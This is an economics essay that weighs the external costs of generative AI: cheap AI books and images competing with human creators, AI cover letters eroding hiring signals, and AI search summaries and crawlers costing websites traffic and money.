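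Their findings seem to conflict with those of Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that authors active before 2023 have released more books since 2024. According to Reimers and Waldfogel's latest abstract, these authors' output without AI has stayed stable. Both findings can be true, because an author can publish as many books as before and earn less on each. The steady readership of human-written books reported in the paper's earlier version is harder to explain. But that result covers all 30 of Amazon's categories and relies on ratings instead of revenue, so it could miss a drop in self-published fiction.

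### Images, illustrations and 3D models

Evidence from stock images is closer to an experiment. In December 2022, one of the largest marketplaces began to accept AI-made images if sellers labelled them, but it excluded them from some markets, partly because of legal concerns about images with brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared changes in the open markets with changes in the closed ones over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends common to both.

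*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the newest estimates from this research. In the open markets, image production rose by 136 percent and total sales by 82 percent. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28 percent, the number of artists making them by 29 percent, and their output by 15 percent. Average quality rose by 10 percent, and by 2 percent among images made without AI, which suggests that weaker artists left. In the 2025 version, "quality" meant a model's prediction of how well an image would sell, so it reflects buyers' tastes more than artistic merit. Some human artists moved into niches, and if any moved into the closed markets, the comparison overstates how far human artists retreated.

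It is less clear whether buyers also got more variety. Goldberg and Lam reported an increase of 28 to 35 percent, but according to the newer abstract, AI images cluster around similar types, which may limit how much variety they add.

Buyers seem to have benefited here, though in unusually good conditions. The marketplace already pays for part of the sorting by reviewing every submission by hand for quality and originality. It also charges by subscription, and customers with unused downloads can take another image at no extra cost, so buyers may have gained less than the rise in sales suggests. Goldberg and Lam found that the quality of the images people bought improved much less in large markets than in small ones, a possible sign of clutter.

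The art-sharing site Pixiv is a market without that kind of screening, and viewing is free. An AI generator for anime-style pictures came out in October 2022. A month later, about 22 percent of new illustrations on the site were AI-made, but only 4 percent of new comics were, because comics need characters to look the same from panel to panel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses comic artists as the comparison group. Illustrators who did not use AI posted 10.1 percent fewer works after the launch, and those who linked to a commercial page posted 14.3 percent fewer. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. The decline was steeper for fan art of a series such as Pokémon when AI users had posted more fan art of that series, which points to competition and not just a general fear of AI. Fewer bookmarks could mean that viewers preferred the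 AI pictures or that they no longer came across the human ones, and the data can't distinguish the two.

Buyers on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in video games, films and 3D printing, have mostly avoided AI-generated ones. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI-generated models make up one in six of those on offer but bring in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. The average AI-generated model earns about an eighteenth as much as the average human-made one. In CGTrader's survey, 20 percent of buyers said they had tried AI and found it not good enough.

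According to the headline of Tangermann's article, AI-generated work has almost no value, but the finding doesn't carry over to books or stock images. It is also weak evidence about harm to buyers, because revenue would be the same whether they never saw the AI-generated models or opened and rejected hundreds of them.

AI-made work can also be the better product. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, then offered them for sale alongside games that an AI had designed on its own. In the first of their three studies, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI's game and 37 cents to play a person's. In a later study, buyers also valued the AI's games more than games by creative professionals. Telling buyers whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no detectable difference.

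But these buyers tried each game before they named a price and didn't have to find it among thousands of others, so the experiment leaves out the problem that might make buyers worse off in a real market. It still weakens any argument that treats AI-made works as inferior by definition, including the fixed ceiling on AI quality in Zhang and Zhang's second model.

### Lost business and real harm

Most of the losses in these studies are pecuniary, since human creators lost sales to works that buyers chose instead. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may benefit from lower prices and greater variety, but call the net effect on welfare unclear. They focus on copyright law, which gives weight to lost sales that an economist would treat as a transfer. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training AI on copyrighted books, the judge suggested that this kind of market dilution could determine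 whether such training is fair use.

Lost sales can also be a sign of waste when prices don't fall, as on the image marketplace, where the platform sets them. Suppose a new seller spends $400 on making images and earns $500, but $450 of that would otherwise have gone to other sellers. If buyers like the new images no better than the old ones, $400 of resources has gone into producing $50 of extra sales. AI reduces this waste because the same images might cost only $10 to make. Cheap generation is therefore more likely to harm buyers by making good works harder to find or driving them out of the market than by using up resources.

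Novels and pictures, like news stories, can disappear for lack of income even if people valued them at more than they cost to make. Human output has fallen on Pixiv and on the image marketplace, but so far not in books. The declines in art are a loss to viewers only if the missing pictures were worth more to them than their replacements, and neither study estimates the value of the missing pictures.

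Distrust would be even harder to detect. None of the books in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample disclosed whether it contained AI text. A reader who feels cheated by one of them may stop trying unknown authors. An honest newcomer then loses a sale, and the reader misses a book she would have liked. In the sales data, this looks the same as a reader losing interest in the genre. The book studies count purchases and ratings by title rather than following individual readers, so they can't show how many people gave up after a bad experience. The data also count a misled reader's purchase as evidence that someone wanted the book.

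### When ranking makes the extra supply harmless

A bad book doesn't harm readers if nobody sees it. Almost nobody sees most e-books that contain AI-generated content, and a ranking that keeps the bad ones out of view lets readers benefit from the few good ones without searching through the rest. To do this, the ranking must depend on what buyers think of a work, not on how much its producer publishes.

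Amazon's ranking may not meet that condition. The romance novelist Coral Hart, who uses AI, told the Guardian that the Kindle algorithm favours authors who publish at least one book a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report that she released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or around 250 per book. Her account is one author's impression of a system that outsiders can't inspect, but if she is right, the ranking promotes bulk publishers instead of hiding them.

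Ranking also works better when buyers can judge a work before they pay for it, because their choices then carry information about quality. Buyers can try a simple game in a minute, but a 3D model that looks fine on screen may fail in the printer. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that short previews make AI-written books hard to recognise. With a subscription, a bad choice costs no extra money but still takes time. In genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, the sales lead of books without AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not treat this as an effect of the subscription, and their data don't separate borrowed books from purchased ones.

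Pixiv could reduce the competition for attention by showing human and AI work on separate pages, as Kim and colleagues suggest. That would help viewers who care about the difference, but it wouldn't sort good AI work from bad, and somebody would still have to check which page each picture belongs on.

New works are the hardest to rank because they have no sales or ratings yet. Readers who buy the next novel by an author they already follow can ignore 200,000 extra titles a month, but readers looking for a new author have to rely on a cover, a short preview and a handful of ratings, and are the most likely to spend an evening on a book they regret.

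## What happens to trust when good writing costs nothing?

A reader considering an unknown author has to judge the book from a short preview, much as an employer has to judge an applicant from a cover letter. Economists call an observable feature a signal when people use it to infer a quality they can't see. AI's effect on trust is easier to study in hiring than in book sales, because the job site Freelancer.com records what applicants wrote, how long they took to write it, whom employers hired and how the work was rated.

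### Why a tailored letter is informative

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how something with no value of its own can still carry information. Suppose an applicant gains $5 in expected earnings if an employer thinks he is a strong programmer. A strong programmer quickly sees what a job involves and can write a letter about it in $2 worth of time, while a weak one would need $8 worth. The strong applicant gains $3 by writing the letter, but the weak one would lose $3, so he sends a stock letter instead. Employers can therefore rely on a tailored letter as a sign of skill, even if the job involves no writing.

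The letter is informative only because it costs the two applicants different amounts. If it cost both $2, both would write one, and if it cost both $8, neither would. A language model cuts the cost to almost nothing for everyone, so employers get tailored letters from strong and weak applicants alike and learn nothing from them. Even a tool that merely halved the cost would lead both to write, because the weak applicant would pay $4 for a letter worth $5 to him.

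### What employers paid for tailoring

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants bid a price between $30 and $250 and attached a short letter. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade letters on nine criteria. Five, which counted double, concerned the specific job, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the task's complexity. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. Letters that nearly copied the same worker's other letters got no points on the first five. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' grades did from each other.

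Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the letters worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Applicants who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters, although the average time spent was only about a minute and a half. Among those hired, applicants who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers were also willing to pay for tailoring. An increase in tailoring of one standard deviation, a typical difference between letters, improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67.

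From late March to July 2024, an increase of one standard deviation in a letter's score was worth only $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of a single point fell even more, by almost two thirds. The average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and letters from the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9. A high score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Employers had lost interest because they could no longer use the differences between letters to judge who would do good work, not because the letters had become more alike.

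To estimate who gains and who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. They inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the time she spent applying and the price she bid. They then simulated the same market with letters that reveal nothing:

| Outcome | Change without informative letters |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
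| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Up by less than 1% |
| Combined gain | −1% |

Price matters more when employers can't see ability, and in this market more able workers tend to need slightly higher pay. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost fare worst, with 24 percent fewer hires. Employers neither gain nor lose much because lower wages make up for weaker workers.

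The simulation is an extreme case because its letters are worthless and its employers can't introduce a new test to replace them. Employers in 2024 still put some value on tailoring. Ability in the model is also inferred from behaviour, so a worker who spends longer on applications because he has a quiet week looks more able than he is. The inferred ability did predict five-star ratings, which suggests that it partly reflects real ability.

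### A button that writes the letter

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its larger membership plans, which started at $8.95 a month, a button that wrote a tailored cover letter for them. Employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the button's effects using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. Its measure of tailoring is how closely a letter's distinctive words match those in the job post. The figures here come from the paper's November 2026 revision.

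Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers sent more than three quarters of these letters within a minute of pressing the button. People who had previously written generic letters improved most. Access to the tool also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, a private message from the employer, by about 5 percent, but this estimate did not hold up when its assumptions were tested. *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a summary from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, reports that economists at Tilburg University found ChatGPT improved applicants' letters but not their chances of getting a job. ChatGPT mainly polished the generic parts, while the Dutch recruiters cared about personal motivation and clear writing.

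On Freelancer.com, the link between tailored cover letters and callbacks weakened by 52 percent after the launch, and the link between tailored letters and job offers disappeared. The change began within a month. It was larger among employers who had hired before, perhaps because they knew what letters used to look like.

Only about 17 percent of letters after the launch came from the tool, yet the link with callbacks also weakened by 36 percent for letters written without it. This suggests that AI users made other people's letters less credible. But some of those letters may have come from ChatGPT, whose stronger GPT-4 model had appeared a month before the tool. Cui and colleagues also had no unaffected market for comparison, so other changes on the site could account for part of the decline.

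They found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work, and no change in wages. The steady hiring rate fits Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the number of hires barely changes but different people are hired. Wages in the simulation also fall 5 percent, which doesn't match the steady wages found here, at least over the first five months. In Galdin and Silbert's longer data, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108 after ChatGPT's release, though much else changed over those years.

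### Job posts that waste applicants' time

Employers send signals too, since a carefully written job post suggests that they intend to hire. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) ran an experiment on an online job market that offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft. These employers spent 44 percent less time writing and were 19 percent more likely to post a job, but they made no more hires. The extra jobs came from people who were less serious about hiring, and the posts were vaguer, so applicants wasted time on them.

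An earlier draft, Wiles and Horton's *More, but Worse* (2024), gives a sense of how much time. Employers offered an AI draft of a job post were 20 percent more likely to post the job, received 5 percent more applications per posted job and were 18 percent less likely to hire once they had posted. Together, these imply about 26 percent more applications for roughly the same number of hires. Some of these applications might otherwise have gone to other employers on the site, so the market-wide total may have risen by less.

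The employer saves time with every draft and doesn't pay for the hours applicants lose. Those hours are easier to recognise as an external cost than a letter's lost credibility because they are wasted time, like the ten seconds a reader loses on a junk page.

### When AI makes experts easier to spot

Cheap writing doesn't always make people harder to judge. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, work out when it does, using a model in which the quality of a pitch is a sum:

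pitch quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The boost is how much AI improves a given person's pitch. Everyone in the model makes the same effort, so an evaluator has to separate expertise from the boost and the noise. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it adds noise and makes screening worse. A boost that favours novices usually makes screening worse still, because it narrows the gap between them and experts. But if AI helps experts much more than novices, it widens the gap and makes experts easier to identify.

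For example, suppose that expertise, the boost from AI and the noise all vary by the same amount. Without AI, a pitch accounts for half of the variation in expertise. With AI, it accounts for a third if the boost is unrelated to expertise, and four fifths if the two are perfectly correlated. AI improves screening only if the correlation is above about 0.37, so a slight advantage for experts isn't enough.

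In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues had 343 people write pitches as job candidates or entrepreneurs. Each wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience in hiring or investing judged whether each writer had worked in the field. When writers could use ChatGPT, the judges' errors were 4 to 9 percent larger, and their demand for more expensive checks, such as a background investigation, rose by 6 to 9 percent.

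Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT made the judgments more accurate, because it helped experts more than novices. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that writers needed some command of English to get good results from ChatGPT, and that experts at least knew the English terms in their field.

This advantage may have shrunk since 2023 if newer models require less of their users. Unlike real employers, the experiment's evaluators knew which pitches had been written with ChatGPT's help. The ChatGPT version was also always a second draft, so part of the difference may come from rewriting. On Freelancer.com, the tool helped weaker letter writers most, which makes screening harder.

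AI also does less harm when it helps someone present facts that an employer can check. Wiles, in *Artificial Intelligence in Labor Market Matching*, found that AI-improved résumés made workers more likely to get hired, with no harm to employers or to the quality of matches. The workers had written these résumés themselves, and the tool mostly corrected spelling and grammar. Galdin and Silbert similarly distinguish writing to inform from writing to persuade. Employers learn more if applicants use AI to explain which jobs they want, but less if everyone uses it to look like the best candidate. Job posts both inform and persuade, since they describe the work and suggest how serious the employer is.

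### What replaces the letter

When letters lose their value, employers turn to other evidence. On Freelancer.com, the link between callbacks and reputation, a score the site calculates from past reviews, grew 22 percent stronger after the letter-writing tool arrived. This favours established workers. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, 84 percent of applicants had never had a job through the site, though they sent only about a fifth of the applications. Reputation is also a poor substitute for a letter. Together with the other characteristics employers could see, it explained only about 3 percent of the variation in the ability that letters had revealed.

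Employers can also interview more people, set a test or offer a short trial job. These all take more time or money than reading a letter, and AI may help applicants with some of them too. The site could charge an application fee or deposit to make letters costly again. Cui and colleagues warn that first-time job seekers and college applicants have no reviews to rely on. The steady hiring rate on Freelancer.com may therefore be a poor guide to what happens to them.

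### Is the lost information an external cost?

Losing a signal doesn't always make people worse off in total. Suppose that half the applicants in the Spence example are strong and that employers, unable to tell them apart, pay everyone for average ability. Each applicant now gains $2.50 from a letter that takes no time to write. The strong applicant used to come out $3 ahead, so they lose 50 cents, while the weak one gains $2.50. Together they are $2 better off, which is the value of the time the strong applicant no longer spends writing.

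Applicants did waste a lot of time on the old letters. Before ChatGPT, the average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's sample drew 29 applications. At a minute and a half each, applicants together spent about 43 minutes on a job that only one of them could get.

When the wrong person gets the work, society loses, because an employer's loss from a broken website is no one else's gain. In the simulation, the combined gain to workers and employers falls by 1 percent after counting the writing time saved. Workers' 4 percent loss looks much larger mainly because they receive only about a third of the combined gain. Employers save on wages but lose nearly as much from weaker work, so most of what workers lose is a loss to society rather than a transfer to employers. The loss is small in this market for $100 coding jobs, but it could be larger where a bad hire is harder to undo.

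A formal model in the first draft of their paper, from September 2025, shows how Cui and colleagues think one person's use of AI affects others:

expected ability = average + w × (letter score − average − A × g)

Here "average" is the average before AI, A is the number of points the tool adds to a letter, g is the chance that a letter with this score had AI's help, and w, between 0 and 1, reflects how reliable letters are. Suppose w is one half and the tool adds 10 points. Before the tool existed, an employer who read a letter 20 points above average would have judged its writer 10 points above average in ability. If she now thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI helped, she takes 6 points off the letter and judges the writer only 7 points above average. Someone who wrote the letter by hand gets the same deduction, and the best honest writers are suspected most because better letters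 are more likely to have had AI's help.

Each new user raises that suspicion slightly for everyone, but users don't consider this effect and the tool's price doesn't reflect it. The added suspicion is a true externality to the extent that it leads to worse hires, and Zhang and Zhang's stock of public trust is a broader version of the same idea. Freelancer.com has some reason to limit the damage because it runs the market where it introduced the tool, but no single company has the same reason to protect the credibility of college essays or ordinary emails.

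The harm from one more AI-written letter also depends on how many there are already. In this model, employers learn least from small differences between letters when there is an even chance that AI helped. If everyone used the tool and it added the same 10 points to each letter, employers could subtract 10 from each and rank applicants as before. Real tools help weak writers more, so universal use would not fully restore the ranking. Once employers ignore letters, one more generated letter can't make the others less informative, though it may still take someone's time to open.

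## Is the traffic that websites lose to AI answers an external cost?

An AI-generated answer can cost other people money even when it is good. In May 2024, Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes from web pages, usually placed above the ordinary links. Someone who finds the answer there may not visit the pages it came from, and the publishers of those pages then earn nothing from advertisers for supplying it. Many publishers want Google to pay for this. But losing visitors to a rival is a pecuniary loss, and it becomes an external cost only if it has some further effect, such as less reporting or fewer volunteers writing encyclopedia articles.

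### How many visits websites lose

The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment that Agarwal and Sen (2026) report in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who searched mainly with Google and used Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension also removed every AI Overview for 374 randomly chosen participants and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal page, and the remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query.

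The April 2026 draft put the loss of clicks at 38 percent, and the June revision raised it to 39.8 percent. In the revised figures, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, about 41 percent of searches triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, people clicked on unpaid results an average of 0.37 times when they saw the overview and 0.62 times when the extension hid it. The share of searches that led to no outside website was 73 percent with the overview and 54 percent without. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

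Most searches had no overview, so the overall loss is smaller. People who saw Google's normal page clicked 0.53 times per search across all their searches. Combined with the other figures, this implies that overviews reduced outside websites' unpaid clicks from Google by about 16 percent. People did not search more often to make up for the lost clicks, and their clicks on advertisements did not change.

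The loss fell mostly on the top few results, and only when the overview appeared above them. Google decides where each overview goes, so this pattern may partly reflect the kinds of questions people asked. Links inside the overviews did little to replace the missing visits, producing about 8 percent of clicks, according to an article by Agarwal and Sen on the revised results.

Google replies that the remaining clicks are "higher-quality" because people who still click are more interested in what they find. If so, participants who saw overviews should have stayed longer on the websites they visited or returned to Google less often, but they did neither. Google's vice president Nick Fox has also questioned studies of falling traffic, saying that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

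Participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it about the same with or without overviews. Over 95 percent noticed no change to the page or weren't sure. Overviews may still help users, because a five-point rating after two weeks can easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. The sample also leaves out phones, where a summary takes up more of the screen.

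Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa published a similar experiment with 1,100 participants in August 2026. *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) reports that removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points. Sending people to AI Mode lowered that share by 18.8 points and reduced their trust in what they found. The 8.8 points can't be compared directly with the 39.8 percent because the units differ. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) puts the loss in both experiments at about 40 percent on searches where an overview appears.

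Earlier evidence pointed the same way but could not establish the cause. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The researchers also collected the results pages again in April, so some may have differed from the pages people saw.

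Overviews appeared on about 18 percent of searches in that study. By mid-2026 they appeared on 43 percent of American searches, according to a figure Liu cites from the analytics firm Similarweb. If each overview still has the same effect, websites now lose a much larger share of their search traffic than they did in early 2025.

### Why one Wikipedia study reports both 15 and 5 percent

Wikipedia publishes its traffic figures, so researchers can measure changes in its traffic without relying on Google or a paid panel. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares Wikipedia's English articles with articles on the same subjects in other languages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites that study for a 15 percent loss of traffic, but the estimate in the study's October 2026 version is about 5 percent.

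The two versions use different data, but the larger problem is how the April version calculated the loss. It counted all visits to 52,262 English articles, whether or not they came from a search engine, and compared them with visits to the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions. The averages in its own table, with the four other languages combined, show what happened:

| Average daily views per article | Before March 22, 2024 | After | Change |
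|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −17% |
| Four other languages | 153 | 133 | −14% |

The average English article lost 242 of its 1,458 daily views, while the average article in another language lost 21 of its 153. The April version attributes the difference of about 221 views, or 15 percent of the English article's original traffic, to AI Overviews. This assumes that without overviews, the English article would have lost no more views than the other, even though it started with more than nine times as many. But traffic fell by a similar percentage in both groups, and by that measure the English articles did only about 4 percent worse.

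The October version compares percentages and counts only visits from search engines. Search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German edition and 4.82 percent relative to the French, with roughly half a million articles in each comparison. The average of the two declines is equivalent to about 100 million visits a month.

An overall loss of 5 percent is compatible with a 40 percent loss on searches that show an overview. In a hypothetical case where half of Wikipedia's search visitors were American and a fifth of their searches triggered an overview, a 40 percent loss on those searches would reduce the total by 4 percent.

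The new estimate is also uncertain because traffic to different language editions can drift apart for reasons unrelated to Google. The result remains clearly negative only if this drift after the launch was at most 40 percent of the largest drift before it in the comparison with German, or 35 percent in the comparison with French. A comparison with Japanese over a shorter period gives a loss of 16.5 percent, but the Japanese audience is so different that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this figure only as evidence that the effect is negative.

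### What publishers report

Publishers' own figures show larger losses, but they have no comparison group. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21 percent of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. About two of those three years passed before Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States, so the feature can't explain the whole decline.

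The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue. This is one of several cases that Xu and colleagues collect, and sites with large losses have more reason to publicize them. Xu and colleagues also cite a survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group, whose members reported a median year-over-year fall of 10 percent in visits from Google during eight weeks of mid-2025. That is much closer to the overall loss in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, though the survey can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from other causes either.

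Chatbots also take readers away from websites by letting people ask questions without using a search engine. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. The comparison exaggerates what publishers lose, since some of the ChatGPT sessions were for tasks such as drafting an email.

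Shi and colleagues also found that 20 to 30 weeks after households started using ChatGPT, they used conventional search engines about 39 percent less. But households choose when to start, so other changes in their lives may have contributed to the drop. When OpenAI gave web search to people who already used ChatGPT without an account, their use of conventional search did not change detectably overall, though it fell among those who had searched least.

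### When a lost visit costs society something

Suppose an article costs $200 to produce and draws 10,000 visitors, each worth 3 cents in advertising revenue. That rate is near the top of the range Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use, and the other numbers are invented. The publisher's revenue is $300. If AI Overviews then keep 4,000 visitors away, revenue drops to $180 and the publisher stops producing articles like this one. If the information was worth 10 cents to each of the 10,000 people who wanted it, they lose $1,000 in value, while the publisher saves $200.

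Now suppose the article costs only $150. The publisher still produces it but loses $120 in revenue. That loss is pecuniary, since advertisers keep the money and readers still get the information. Readers may gain more than the publisher loses. If a reader's time is worth $18 an hour, an accurate overview that saves seven seconds is worth 3.5 cents to the reader, which is more than the 3 cents the publisher would have earned from the visit.

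The external cost therefore comes from work that was only just worth producing, and counting lost visits doesn't show how much of that work there is. A large site with a comfortable profit could lose millions of visits and still publish as much as before, while a small specialist site might close after losing a few thousand. Lost advertising revenue also understates what some publishers lose, because a visitor might have subscribed later.

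Small sites may be more exposed to lost traffic. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same searches around the world and found that AI answers linked to the thousand most visited websites more often than conventional results did, and to less popular sites less often. If small sites also have thinner margins, their losses are more likely to make them stop publishing than the average loss across all sites would suggest.

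Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, apply this reasoning to everything a society knows about current events. In the simplest version of their model, where nobody publishes falsehoods, the stock of information changes like this:

change in stock = [(1 − λ) × v/c]^k − δQ

Q is the stock of information and δ is the rate at which it goes out of date. The term in brackets is the amount of new information that producers add. It depends on v, the value of new information to consumers, and c, the cost of producing it. λ is the share of search time people spend with intermediaries, such as AI systems, instead of on producers' own sites. The exponent k determines how strongly production responds to revenue, and equals 1 in the paper's illustrations.

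When λ rises, producers receive fewer visits and add less information. Old information keeps going out of date, so the stock shrinks. This can make further production harder, because reporters need some existing information to work from, or easier, because a new fact is worth more when people know less.

With the values Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use to draw their charts, raising λ from 20 to 40 percent eventually reduces the stock by about a fifth. If λ goes slightly above 50 percent, production can't keep up with the loss at any level, and the stock falls to zero, which they call an information collapse. These figures depend on a curve they chose for illustration, so they show that a gradual loss of visits could have a sudden effect, but not when it would happen.

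AI also helps people find and use existing information, and in the model this benefit can outweigh the loss from having a smaller stock of information. The model leaves out subscriptions and licence fees, so its producers depend more on visits than many real ones do. On the other hand, it treats information as a public good, which people can use without ever visiting the original source. A newspaper can't charge for most of that benefit, so even before AI it may have had too little reason to report.

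A search engine without rivals would have some reason to protect the websites it relies on, because it would otherwise run out of new material. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that competing AI companies may lack this reason. Each would bear only part of the loss if websites produced less, and could not stop its rivals from taking the readers it left to those websites. Competition from ChatGPT may therefore weaken Google's interest in sending visitors to publishers, even if the competition benefits users in other ways.

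### Are people producing less?

Lower traffic can reduce volunteer work. When the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in 2005, editors outside the blocked area cut their contributions to the Chinese edition by about 43 percent on average, as Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found in the *American Economic Review* in 2011. They attributed the drop to people writing partly because others will read their work. But the block removed most of the audience and many fellow editors at once, so it is weak evidence of what losing 5 percent of search visits would do, especially when the missing visitors may still read Wikipedia's information in an AI Overview.

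Evidence from the AI period is mixed. In a 2024 *PNAS Nexus* paper, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter relative to similar forums within six months of ChatGPT's release. The drop is a loss of public answers, but people probably posted less because they could ask ChatGPT instead. Some of those questions no longer needed a public answer, and paying Stack Overflow for lost visits would not lead people to post them there again.

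On Reddit, by contrast, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found more comments and more people commenting in communities that AI Overviews could cite. Reddit offers conversation as well as answers, so a summary may lead people there instead of replacing the visit. People looking for a recipe or tax guidance have less reason to continue to the source.

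For news, the evidence is mainly layoffs and closures, but publishers cut staff for many reasons. Agarwal and Sen measured visits, not what publishers produced. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe falling contributions as a possible result of lower traffic but did not estimate the effect. Researchers could count original stories before and after overviews appeared, and compare publishers that lost many readers to them with publishers that lost few. A drop in the number of stories would not be enough to calculate the damage, because a local investigation and a rewritten press release each count as one story.

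The theoretical case for calling lost traffic an external cost is therefore strong, but the evidence on its size is weak. A tax or payment equal to publishers' lost revenue would almost certainly exceed the external damage from some searches, where production continues, and could fall far short of it for others, where important reporting stops.

### The cost of serving crawlers

AI companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that request one page after another. The cost of answering these requests is easier to classify as an external cost than lost traffic is, because servers, network capacity and electricity are real resources, and a crawler's operator usually doesn't pay the website for using them.

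The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. It attributed most of the increase to crawlers collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to request the same popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps on servers near them. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from its central data centres, and this costs more.

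Donors pay for this capacity. Crawling may still be worthwhile, because the resulting AI system can be worth more than the servers cost. But a crawler operator who pays nothing for the servers has little reason to avoid downloading the same page repeatedly. Websites can list the crawlers they don't want in a public file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. Blocking them by technical means takes work and sometimes shuts out human readers too.

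### Why almost nobody opted out

Until 2026, a website could keep its content out of AI Overviews only by accepting less traffic from ordinary search. It could leave Google's search results or remove the short description under its links. In a 2019 Google experiment, showing links in a way similar to the latter cut traffic to news publishers by 45 percent. Publishers complained that Google had tied a service they needed to one they did not want to supply.

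On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold content from its AI features without a penalty in search. Google made a new setting available to some British site owners on June 17 and to websites worldwide on August 31. The setting removes a whole domain, subdomain or directory from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google says the setting does not affect a site's ordinary search ranking.

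Outsiders cannot see whether a website has used the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their place in ordinary results but disappeared from the sources in AI Overviews. Websites that had already blocked AI crawlers seemed most likely to leave AI Overviews, but at least 99.5 percent of 14,871 such sites still appeared as sources a week after the worldwide launch.

Sites did not leave AI Overviews in large numbers later either. By mid-November, the share of sites that never appeared as sources had not risen among small or large sites. The rate at which AI Overviews cited the typical site that blocked Google's AI training crawler rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to sites that blocked no AI crawlers. This method could miss a site that withdrew only one section or tried the setting for only a few weeks.

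One company, Zyppy, which advises websites on search rankings, tried the setting and reported that its appearances in Google's AI features fell by more than 99 percent within an hour. The setting seems to work, so the low uptake needs another explanation.

A site that leaves AI Overviews on its own has little to gain. Suppose ten similar websites each lose 400 visits a month to the overviews and each receive 30 from links inside them. If one site leaves, it gives up its 30 visits and gets back few or none of the 400, because Google can still write its summaries from the other nine. If all ten left and Google had no other source, the overviews would disappear and each site would gain a net 370 visits a month.

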